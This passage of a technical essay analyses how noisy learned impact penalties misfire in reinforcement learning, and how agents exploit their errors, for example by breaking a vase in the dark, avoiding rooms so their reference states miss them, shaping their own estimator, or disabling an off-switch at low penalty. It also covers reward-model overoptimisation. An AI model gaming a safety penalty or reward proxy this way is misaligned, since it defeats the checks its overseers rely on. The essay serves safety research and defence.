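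E[max(D, 0)] = ½ · E|D| = ½ · √2·σ · √(2/π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

With σ = 0.05, a harmless action gets an average penalty of 0.028. A side effect that makes 1% of states completely unreachable adds only about 0.01. Using more reference states doesn't lower the harmless action's average penalty, because each state has the same expected false loss. If the errors are independent, going from 100 to 10,000 reference states only reduces the standard error, from 0.004 to 0.0004.

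The bias is largest for targets whose reachability doesn't change. It shrinks as the true loss grows, because errors are less likely to make the estimated loss negative. With the same σ, a true loss of 0.05 produces an average estimate of 0.060, and a true loss of 0.1 produces an average of 0.1025. When a target's reachability stays at exactly 0 or 1, estimates confined to the range from 0 to 1 can err in only one direction. If these errors follow one half of a Gaussian, the bias is 0.33σ. AUP counts increases as well as decreases, so with full Gaussian errors its bias for an unchanged target doubles from 0.56σ to 1.13σ.

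A designer could reduce the bias in several ways, each with a cost:

- **Averaging several networks before subtracting.** If their errors are independent, 100 networks reduce the bias from 0.028 to 0.0028.
- **Ignoring small losses.** Subtracting 0.14 from every difference before the cut-off reduces the bias to 0.0006. But a complete loss then counts as only 0.86, and most losses below 0.14 disappear.
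- **Learning the difference directly.** Turner and colleagues suggested in 2020 that an agent could learn the advantage of each action over inaction, instead of two separate values. This would replace two errors with one, but they didn't test it.
- **Removing the cut-off.** The errors would then average out to zero, but the agent could again offset a loss with an unrelated gain.

### Why noise makes inaction attractive

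With the last-step baseline in a deterministic environment, an agent that does nothing ends up in the baseline state, so its estimated loss of reachability is zero however inaccurate the network is. Every other action incurs the false penalty.

In Krakovna and colleagues' 2019 version of the Box gridworld, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. With σ = 0.05 and β = 30, noise would subtract another 0.85 points per move. With β = 300, the largest value they tried, the agent would lose more points over six moves than it gains by reaching the goal. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, had already warned that a measure must not raise so many false alarms that no strategy counts as low impact.

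A penalty on every action can also encourage damage, because detours take more actions. Suppose walking around a vase takes two extra steps, which add 0.056 to the penalty. In the room with ten vases, breaking the first one adds 0.5, so the detour still gives the lower penalty. Breaking the fifth adds only 0.031, so a robot that has already broken four vases gets a lower penalty by breaking the fifth than by walking around it.

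If the baseline is instead the state the environment would be in had the agent done nothing since the start, the false penalty continues as long as the current state differs from the baseline, even while the agent stands still. The agent can stop the penalty by restoring the baseline state exactly. Krakovna and colleagues studied this incentive, called offsetting, in a gridworld where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. With discounted relative reachability and this baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The undiscounted version avoided this because moving a vase is reversible, so there was no penalty to remove. Noise in the reachability estimates would create a penalty and could bring the offsetting back.

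### How the discount scales errors

The discount γ determines how much a distant target can contribute to the penalty. The table gives the reachability of targets at three distances, using discounts from earlier experiments:

| Steps to the target | γ = 0.95 (future tasks with a UVFA) | γ = 0.97 (AUP in SafeLife) | γ = 0.99 (exact future tasks) | γ = 0.996 (AUP in gridworlds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
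| 3 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

With γ = 0.95, losing all access to a target 100 steps away adds at most 0.006 to the sum of losses, while noise with σ = 0.05 adds 0.028 for a target whose reachability has not changed. A loss can exceed this noise only if the target is within about 70 steps, or about 355 steps with γ = 0.99.

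A low discount factor γ also increases the penalty for ordinary movement. Moving from three steps away from a target to four lowers its reachability by 0.043 with γ = 0.95, but by only 0.004 with γ = 0.996. In 2019, Turner and colleagues varied γ in a gridworld where the agent could push a crate into a corner. Low values penalized movement substantially, and the agent performed best at about 0.996. Performance fell as γ approached 1, because learning the auxiliary values took more experience.

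Errors also accumulate more when the discount factor γ is high. Any constant error ε in the updates can grow to ε/(1 − γ), as can the excess from taking a maximum over noisy values. This limit is 20ε with γ = 0.95 and 250ε with γ = 0.996. A designer who raises γ to protect distant targets therefore needs more accurate updates, or the extra noise may hide the losses that the higher γ was meant to reveal.

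Converting learned distances into reachability, by contrast, limits the error. Overestimating a distance by 10% lowers the reachability by at most 0.035 for any discount factor γ. The drop is largest for targets about 19 steps away when γ = 0.95, and about 95 steps away when γ = 0.99.

### Estimating the baseline state

Even a perfect estimate of R gives a wrong penalty if the baseline state is wrong. Suppose that in the room with ten vases, a model wrongly predicts that one vase would have broken anyway. A robot that breaks this vase should get a penalty of 1/2 but gets none, because its state matches the predicted baseline. If the model instead fails to predict that a vase would break by itself, a robot that did nothing wrong gets a penalty of 1/2. Averaging over reference states doesn't reduce these errors, because one wrong baseline affects half of them.

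The 2019 experiments avoided the problem by using a perfect model of what happens after a no-op. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues also tried estimating this by sampling from the outcomes the agent had observed after taking a no-op in a given state. If the agent had never taken one there, the algorithm assumed that the state would stay the same.

The results were similar to those with an exact model. But in four of the five environments nothing moves by itself, so the default assumption that a no-op changes nothing is always correct. In Sushi, the algorithm assumes the dish stays still on the belt until the agent has tried a no-op in that state. The baseline may then contain a dish that a person would have eaten by now, which gives the agent a reason to take the dish away. If an agent chooses among five actions at random, the chance that it has never tried a no-op in a state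 is 11% after ten visits and about 1% after twenty, so the memory fills up quickly in small gridworlds. In the SafeLife levels with spawners, nearly every state is new, so the algorithm would almost always use the default.

In random environments, a remembered outcome may differ from what would have happened this time. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If the algorithm draws the baseline outcome separately, then in 9% of cases the vase is broken in the baseline but the real one is intact, so the agent can break it without penalty. In another 9%, the person has broken the real vase but it is intact in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for something the person did.

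A learned world model could generalise to new states, but its errors can leave damage unpenalised. Krakovna and colleagues give an example where this happens even with a correct baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. The agent would also avoid the penalty on a straight road if its model wrongly predicted that doing nothing would cause a crash.

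### Simulating delayed effects

The last-step baseline misses damage that happens later, such as a dropped vase that hasn't landed yet. The remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The algorithm runs one rollout from the current state and one from the baseline state, and compares them. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the reachability of y from a state s with a weighted average over the whole rollout:

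R̄(s;y) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · R(s⁽ᵏ⁾;y), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state after k no-ops from s. If a vase breaks after k steps, the states from then on have a total weight of γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, this weight is 90% for damage two steps away and 8% for damage 50 steps away.

Turner and colleagues used perfect models and compared only the final states of rollouts that ran to the ninth time step. The rollout length made no difference as long as the relevant events happened within it. Without a rollout, the comparison can miss almost all of an action's effect. In their example, an off-switch shuts the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is running. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so doing nothing has almost the same auxiliary value as disabling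 the switch immediately. The penalty for disabling it on the first step is therefore 1. Comparing with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with γ = 0.996.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that the rollout has to be long enough to include delayed effects. With a learned model, a longer rollout also contains more error. Suppose each step adds 0.1 millimetres of error to the predicted position of a rolling ball and increases the existing error by 10%. The prediction is off by 1.4 millimetres after 9 steps and by 12 centimetres after 50, enough for the predicted ball to hit a vase that the real ball would miss. The error cancels if the ball rolls identically in both rollouts, but if the agent has nudged it, the model may predict a collision in only one.

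Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that accumulating uncertainty makes it impossible to compute such rollouts properly. They think the problem is worse for the future-task method, which simulates the baseline from the start of the episode instead of from the last step. They offer arguments but no experiments, and their conclusion is too strong for environments that dampen disturbances. A vase in the middle of a table will probably still be there after a thousand no-ops, and a model can predict this without knowing its exact position. The argument is more convincing for traffic, weather and people.

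Restarting the comparison at every step keeps simulations short, but it can miss damage that the agent could still prevent. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door to go to the shop, where the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A rollout predicts this as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent gets the penalty then, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. One step later, the broken vase is part of what would happen by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Comparing with inaction since the start of the episode gives the agent a reason to close it, but requires a model that stays accurate for the whole episode.

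### Differences the agent didn't cause

In random environments, two rollouts from the same state can differ even with a perfect model. Suppose a random change makes a target unreachable in half of all rollouts. If the current state and the baseline each get one separate rollout, there is a 25% chance that the target is lost in the current state's rollout but not in the baseline's. The average false loss is therefore 0.25, even when the agent does nothing.

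Wainwright and Eckersley measured such differences in SafeLife by simulating levels in which the agent takes no action. In deterministic levels, two such simulations are identical. In levels with spawners, two samples of 1,000 states each still differed by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. This difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states per sample.

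Averaging reduces the false loss only if it comes before the cut-off. If a target's reachability varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 0.3, comparing single rollouts gives an average false loss of about 0.17. Averaging the reachability over 100 rollouts from each state before subtracting reduces this to 0.017. AUP's auxiliary values are expected values, so AUP doesn't add this noise unless the algorithm simulates individual rollouts.

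Using the same random events in both rollouts also helps, but less so in chaotic environments, where small changes grow quickly. In SafeLife, no cell comes to life or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by standing next to it. Taking a step puts the agent on a different square than a no-op would, so the pattern may develop differently in the two rollouts even if every random event is the same.

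In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues used a quick method of computing rollouts that assumed a deterministic environment. The off-switch gridworld is not deterministic, so they reported no results there for the last-step baseline.

Outside a simulator, almost any action has chaotic effects. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which may change the weather, delay a conception by seconds, and lead to a different person being born. They conclude that a penalty should measure only predictable impact. With a probabilistic model, this means comparing expected outcomes, so that effects cancel if the model gives them the same probability whether or not the agent acts. But a poor model gives too many effects the same probability in both cases. If it can't predict whether pushing a shelf will topple the vase on it, the push gets little or no penalty.

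### How tuning β can hide the errors

Designers usually choose β by trial and error, which can turn an overly cautious agent into an overly permissive one. Suppose a task takes 20 actions and earns a reward of 1. With σ = 0.05, noise adds a total penalty of 0.56β, so the agent stops doing the task once β exceeds about 1.8. The designer will then lower β until the agent works again. But with β at 1.8, the penalty for a side effect that removes 1% of states is 0.018, so the agent will cause the side effect if doing so earns 2% more reward. If σ were 0.005, the designer could use a β ten times as large, and the penalty for the same side effect would be 0.18.

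The task reward doesn't reveal this problem. In the 2020 future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent earn the required reward. When the penalty is noisy, this rule gives a smaller β, so the agent still earns that reward but with less protection against side effects. In 2019, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure that included side effects. That method can correct a penalty that is uniformly too small, but the designer must already know which side effects to look for.

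Turner and colleagues suggested lowering the penalty's weight until the agent behaves effectively, to reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. This is sensible when the value estimates are accurate, but if they are noisy, the weight at which the agent becomes effective may be too low to prevent damage.

The SafeLife results are consistent with a noisy penalty. With the one-number encoder, more training levels led to more side effects and less reward. Turner and colleagues speculated that one number might be too little to encode many levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and the penalty less meaningful. But they didn't isolate this effect, and more levels may simply make the task harder to learn.

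The table shows the effect of each error at a fixed β:

| Source of error | Effect on the penalty | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same error for s and b | None | None |
| All reachabilities too low by the same factor | Too small by that factor | Too permissive |
| Independent errors for s and b | Positive for harmless actions | Too timid |
| Nearly the same output for intact and broken objects | Close to zero | Blind to the damage |
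| Too few reference states | Usually misses rare losses | Blind to rare losses |
| Maximum over noisy action values | Too small for unreachable targets | Too permissive |
| Low discount | Small for distant losses, large for ordinary moves | Blind to distant losses, too timid nearby |
| "Nothing changes" as the default baseline | Includes natural changes | Too timid, or interferes |
| Baseline model predicts damage that wouldn't happen | Leaves out the same damage by the agent | Too permissive |
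| Rollout too short | Leaves out later damage | Blind to delayed effects |
| Long rollout with an inaccurate model | Includes false differences | Usually too timid |
| Separate random events in the two rollouts | Includes chance differences | Too timid |

A designer can measure several of these errors before training the agent by computing the penalty in cases where the answer is known. The penalty for a step across an empty floor shows how heavily harmless actions are falsely penalized. Comparing two inaction rollouts from the same state should give a penalty of zero, and anything above that comes from randomness or errors in the model. Breaking a vase in a simulator shows how strongly the penalty responds to damage. If the penalty for breaking the vase is little more than the penalty for the step, changing β won't help, because it multiplies both.

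## How an agent can exploit errors in the penalty

An agent's choice of actions determines which estimation errors affect its reward. Training favours actions that combine a high task reward with a low estimated penalty, so the agent repeats harmful actions whose penalty is underestimated and avoids harmless ones whose penalty is overestimated. Even if the errors average out to zero over all possible actions, they are therefore mostly underestimates among the actions the agent takes. An exploitable gap is a difference between the estimated and the true penalty that the agent can use to gain task reward.

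### The least penalised of many harmful actions

Suppose a robot can break a vase in many ways, by approaching it from different angles and at different speeds. Each way has a true penalty of 0.5 and saves the robot 0.3 in task reward. With β = 1 and accurate estimates, breaking the vase never pays. Now add an independent Gaussian error with σ = 0.1 to each estimate. The table shows the lowest estimate the robot can expect to find:

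| Ways to break the vase | Lowest estimated penalty, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

When the agent can choose among about 30 ways to break the vase, the lowest penalty estimate falls below 0.3 on average, and the agent does better by breaking the vase, even though the average error over all the ways is zero.

In practice, the robot may have fewer errors to choose from than the table shows. A network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so 10,000 slightly different approaches may contain only a few independent errors. Averaging over reference states also helps if the errors differ from target to target. With 100 reference states, an error of σ = 0.1 per target shrinks to 0.01 in the average, and the lowest of 10,000 estimates is 0.46. But if the network confuses a broken vase with an intact one, the same error affects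 every target with an intact vase, and averaging doesn't remove it.

Some errors give the agent nothing to exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so choosing the highest score does no damage. The harm from an error depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. In a reachability penalty with the last-step baseline, a constant overestimate for every action except the no-op would make the agent too reluctant to act, but it wouldn't make one way of breaking the vase look better than another.

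An estimator can also be accurate on ordinary behaviour and still fail under optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often it occurs | True acceptability | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Over ordinary outputs, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability, and average acceptability is 0.74. A system that always picks the output with the highest learned reward picks C every time, and average acceptability drops to 0.4.

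### Breaking the vase in the dark

States unlike the training data are an obvious place to look for false reach. Suppose a robot's estimator was trained on daylight recordings. In daylight, once a vase is broken, it correctly gives targets with the vase intact a reachability of 0. In the dark, the camera images show almost nothing, so the estimate depends only on the distance to the target's position. The robot can switch off the light, break the vase without penalty, and switch the light back on. With the last-step baseline, the broken vase is by then part of the baseline state. With γ = 0.95, each use of the switch lowers the reachability of any target by at most 0.05, because the robot can reverse it in one step.

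If the baseline is inaction since the start, the penalty appears as soon as the light comes back on, so the robot gains by leaving the room dark. The robot can learn either version without understanding the estimator, as long as it switches off the light by chance a few times during training and earns more reward when it does. Raising β, the usual response to side effects, strengthens the incentive, because the robot gains β times the missing penalty.

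A newly deployed robot is likely to encounter such states without looking for them. Schimpf and Fluri argue that an agent has to learn reachability during an exploration phase. Estimates learned in a development environment may not carry over to the real world, and if the agent explores in the real world, nothing ensures that it behaves safely until it has finished learning.

A designer can reduce this gap by having the agent stop and ask in unfamiliar situations. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) suggests treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. That wouldn't work in the dark room, where the estimated penalty is low. Disagreement between several separately trained networks would be a better signal, unless they all make the same mistake about dark images.

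### Damage that the embedding leaves out

If an embedding omits small objects, the penalty can make an agent more likely to damage them. Suppose a robot can clear its path either by wedging a cabinet permanently out of place or by knocking a small vase off a shelf, and the embedding encodes the cabinet but not the vase. Without the penalty, the robot does whichever is quicker. With the penalty, it knocks the vase off the shelf even if moving the cabinet would be slightly quicker.

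Lindner and colleagues describe a similar case with a system that controls a chemical plant. The system is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether the waste is oxygen or poison. It therefore chooses the reaction that yields the most product and the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because the system shuts down the plant if the weight is high and may still release toxic waste if it is low.

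Lindner and colleagues also note that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features, in which case the designer would no longer control how coarse they are. This is a risk for Krakovna's proposal to take the penalty's features from the agent's own network. If training adjusts those features to increase the penalised reward, it could do so by giving broken and intact vases the same vector.

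The designer can prevent this by using a separate encoder that isn't trained on the penalised reward. The encoder may still omit things, so tests should focus on objects along the agent's quickest routes, because the agent gains the most by breaking those.

### Rooms the agent never enters

Suppose a robot has to stack heavy boxes, and the most convenient spot is in front of the pantry door. The robot's 100 reference states come from its own experience. If 10 of them are inside the pantry, permanently blocking the door adds at most 0.1 to the penalty. If the robot has never opened the door, none of these states are inside, so blocking the door adds nothing.

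Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the robot only a weak reason to deliberately avoid the pantry. It compares returns within an episode, so looking inside counts against the robot only if it changes the penalty before the episode ends. With the store that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2020, looking at 20 new states would add only 0.2 reference states on average. If the pantry is missing from the store, the more likely reason is that the robot has no task there.

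Selection can also produce the gap, even if no robot plans for it. If a designer trains several robots and keeps the one with the highest penalised reward, a robot that happened never to open the pantry has an advantage. An agent that could predict how its exploration would change later penalties might avoid the pantry deliberately, but this requires much more foresight than the gridworld agents had.

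The designer can prevent this by collecting the reference states before the task begins, so that the agent's behaviour during the task doesn't affect the sample. A second policy, rewarded only for reaching new states, can explore the environment, and the designer can add states from places it missed.

### An agent that trains its own estimator

In the future-task experiments, the value network learned from the agent's own steps while the agent was learning its task, so what the agent practised affected the penalty. For example, a household robot that cannot pick up cups has a low estimated reachability for "cup on the shelf", so it receives almost no penalty for smashing the cup. Practice would raise both the estimate and the penalty. If the robot finishes its task faster by knocking cups over, it gets more reward if it doesn't learn to pick them up.

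Feedback between the agent's behaviour and its training data can cause this on its own. A robot that smashes the cups early in each episode has none left to practise with, so the estimate stays low, and so does the penalty for smashing them. A robot that finishes its task right after breaking a vase records few steps with the vase broken, so the network has little data from which to learn that an intact vase is out of reach. To shape the data on purpose, an agent would again have to predict how its behaviour affects later training.

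If the designer freezes the estimator before the agent starts training, the agent can't influence it. But the agent can still learn behaviour that was absent from the estimator's training data, and the estimates may be wrong there. Turner and colleagues took this risk when they used a frozen network in SafeLife.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, compared a frozen and a retrained network in a related setting. They rewarded agents with a classifier that had learned from examples what a completed task looks like. The frozen classifier learned once to distinguish these examples from states that a random policy visits. Their own method kept retraining the classifier, with the current policy's states as new negative examples. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, for the version that rewards being at the goal at every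 step:

| Task | Frozen classifier | Retrained classifier | True reward (1 inside the goal region) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object, from images | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so with the frozen classifier it made almost no progress. In a second version, where it only had to reach the goal at least once, the ant ended up 3.93 metres away on average, farther than it started. Fu and colleagues warn that an agent can learn to exploit a classifier, but these results don't prove that the ant did. The frozen classifier may have given it no useful direction. Either way, training the classifier on random behaviour worked poorly for an agent that was learning.

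Retraining brings other difficulties. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) explains that a classifier that easily distinguishes goal states from the robot's own states gives the robot very little reward to learn from, so the designer has to regularize the classifier. A reachability estimator also needs better labels. Fu and colleagues could treat the policy's states as negative examples, but a designer cannot assume that the estimator overstates reachability from every state the agent favors, and has to determine which targets are actually unreachable from those states. One compromise is to freeze the estimator for a while, collect the states the agent now visits, have a separate goal-reaching policy try to reach the reference states from them, and retrain the estimator before freezing it again.

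### What happens to learned rewards

The side-effect experiments by Krakovna's and Turner's groups measured only how often damage occurred. Either random errors in the penalty or an agent exploiting its errors could explain that damage. To distinguish them, one could compare the penalty's errors in the states a trained agent visits with its errors in the states a random agent visits. Many more underestimates in the trained agent's states would suggest exploitation.

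The evidence is more direct for reward models, which are networks that learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, so they could calculate the true reward of every answer. The language model optimised a proxy, which was a second, learned reward model. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the gold reward rose to a peak and then declined, while the proxy reward kept rising.

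*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula that fits this curve:

gold reward = x · (A − C · log x)

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. A and C are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gold reward peaks at x = e^(A/C − 1) and falls back to zero at e times that distance. Since the KL divergence is the square of x, the whole gain is lost at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. The same formula fitted methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, so the problem also occurs without an explicit proxy.

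Recent experiments have found the same pattern with other kinds of proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on lists of grading criteria and tested them on a different benchmark. In the medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In the science test, the gold score fell 22 percentage points from its peak within 600 steps.

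*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a pool of 320 held-out questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers became longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

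*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis in which true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

An agent can also keep increasing a reward model's score, but it can't reduce a reachability penalty below zero, which it already gets by doing nothing. So it has a reason to look for errors in the penalty only when they help with its task. The future-task reward without a baseline lacks this protection because it rewards the agent for being in states from which many goals seem reachable. The agent therefore gains by seeking out states where reachability is overestimated, even if it has no task.

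### Planners that pursue impossible targets

The closest evidence concerns learned reachability and comes from *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. In its experiments, agents cross a grid full of lava to collect a sword and a shield and then defeat a monster. They cannot drop either item, so an agent with the sword can never return to a state without it. A generative model proposes intermediate targets, and a planner chooses among them. About 3% of the proposed targets were states that cannot exist in the game, and about 5% were possible states that the agent could no longer reach.

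If the planner picked five proposals at random, 34% of its plans would contain at least one impossible target. But planners prefer short routes, and a false estimate can make a route through an impossible target look short. LEAP, one of the tested planners, commits to a single chain of targets, so one bad target can ruin the plan. On the 12 by 12 board, LEAP failed so often that the researchers couldn't interpret the results, and they switched to an 8 by 8 board.

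The researchers added an evaluator to reject impossible targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* calls it a firewall. It estimates how likely the agent is to reach a target after one step, two steps and so on. Half of its training targets came from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generative model. When a training pair contains an impossible target, the update pushes the estimated number of steps towards infinity. With the evaluator, the planners chose impossible targets significantly less often and did better on new boards. The paper stresses that more training on poorly chosen pairs would not have corrected the errors.

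A planner that heads for an impossible target fails at its own task, so it benefits from more accurate estimates. An agent under a reachability penalty never has to travel to its reference states. If it breaks a vase and the estimate wrongly treats a state with the vase intact as still reachable, the agent keeps the reward for breaking the vase and never makes the failed attempt that would reveal the error. The agent therefore benefits from the error, and the designer has to supply the failed attempts needed to correct it.

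### Pessimism on one side only

Training several networks and using the highest penalty that any of them gives can reduce underestimates. With 100 ways to break the vase, the lowest estimated penalty rises from 0.25 with one network to 0.46 with five whose errors are independent, close to the true 0.5. If all five networks make the same errors, it stays at 0.25. The method also raises the false penalty for harmless actions. An action with a true penalty of zero gets 0.12 on average with five networks, compared with 0.04 with one.

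It matters where the designer applies this pessimism. In value learning, pessimism usually means lowering every uncertain value, which can cancel the penalty because the penalty is a difference between two values. Suppose the vase is broken and the target is a state with the vase intact. Its true reachability is 0.86 from the baseline state and 0 from the current state, and three networks give these estimates:

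| Network | From the baseline state | From the current state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Taking the lowest estimate for both states gives a loss of 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, less than a third of the true loss. If the networks had so little data on this target that both values fell to zero, the loss would disappear altogether. The cautious choice is the highest estimate for the baseline state and the lowest for the current state:

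ℓ̂(y) = max( R_high(b;y) − R_low(s;y), 0 )

This gives 0.81, but it also penalises doing nothing. An agent still in the baseline state would receive a penalty of 0.86 − 0.30 = 0.56 merely because the networks disagree. Subtracting within each network first and then taking the largest difference avoids this, giving 0.70 for the broken vase and zero for doing nothing.

The future-task reward needs the same care. In a deterministic environment, it is the smaller of the agent's value and the baseline value. If pessimism lowers the baseline value from 0.86 to 0.30, an agent that has reduced its own value to 0.30 still gets full credit.

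### Finding the gaps before the agent does

A designer can also use a simulator to look for underestimates of the penalty. The designer rewards a second agent, called an adversary, for causing damage at a low estimated penalty, then adds the cases it finds to the estimator's training data with the correct labels.

The first rounds of correction help the most. Suppose the vase can break in 10,000 ways, the errors are as before, and each round corrects the 100 lowest estimates without changing the others. The lowest remaining estimate rises from 0.11 to 0.27 after the first round but only to 0.29 after the second. Similarly, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

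An audit checks the penalty on transitions known to be irreversible, such as those that Shaik and Venkataraman labelled by searching for a way back. In the same example, the penalty would pass an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen ways to break the vase, because its average error on them is almost exactly zero, even though the agent uses the one way whose penalty is 0.39 too low. An audit therefore has to include transitions that the trained agent takes, and the designer has to repeat it as the agent changes.

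*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends checking regularly, when scoring software agents, that the proxy still ranks known cases in the same order as an independent measure. For a reachability penalty, the known cases could be a step across the floor, a moved chair and a broken vase, each tested in many rooms and lighting conditions. Lindner and colleagues suggest borrowing from finance, where developers test a trading system on past data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. Such a stress test might reveal the false reach in the dark room before deployment.

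### Optimising less

Another approach leaves the errors in place and limits how hard the agent searches for them. The simplest limit is to stop training early. *Rubric Dropout* could locate the peak at step 240 because it had a gold score, but a designer with a reliable measure of side effects would hardly need to estimate the penalty. Restricting how far the policy may move from a trusted starting policy doesn't require a gold score, but it is hard to know how strict to be. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy had already dropped to 33% at a very small KL divergence of about 0.007.

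Quantilization instead limits the search by having the agent pick at random from, say, the best 1% of its actions rather than always taking the best one. If 1 action in 10,000 exploits an error and ranks first, an ordinary agent takes it every time, while the quantilizing agent takes it 1% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues object that this doesn't consistently remove the incentive for side effects, since the agent still sometimes samples harmful actions. Over 100 decisions like this one, the chance of taking the harmful action at least once is 63%. That risk may be acceptable if the harm is a scratched floor, but not if it is irreversible damage to something valuable.

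Neither limit helps if the agent's ordinary route causes the damage. If a robot's embedding leaves out a vase in its path, the robot can break the vase without searching for an error in the penalty.

### False security

When asked on AXRP how her research might do harm, Krakovna described a designer who adds an impact measure that seems to work to a highly capable system. After deployment, the system games the measure, or the measure fails to cover an important case. Without the measure, the designer might have been more careful and added other safeguards, which could have been more useful.

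Adding a penalty can make an agent less safe if the designer then removes another safeguard. In the Vase gridworld, the learned future-task reward cut breakages from 100% of episodes to 12%. Suppose a human supervisor would prevent 90% of breakages. Replacing the supervisor with the penalty would then raise the breakage rate from 10% to 12%. Using both would lower it to 1.2% if they fail independently, but they may not, for instance if both rely on the same camera in a dark room.

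An imperfect penalty can still be worth having, because even an underestimated one deters damage that brings the agent only a small gain. In the first example, an estimate of 0.25 still stops the robot from breaking the vase to save 0.2. Krakovna described low impact on AXRP as a "minimalistic" form of alignment, a rough rule that may be easier to specify than everything people value and could still prevent catastrophes when the agent doesn't do quite what they wanted. Lindner and colleagues also consider impact penalties a promising idea for safer systems, despite the unsolved problems they list.

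The protection an imperfect penalty offers depends on the agent. Krakovna and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding loopholes in their specifications. A penalty that prevents most accidents by a simple robot may therefore prevent far fewer when a stronger planner optimises against the same estimates. A designer who replaces the agent therefore has to test the penalty again.
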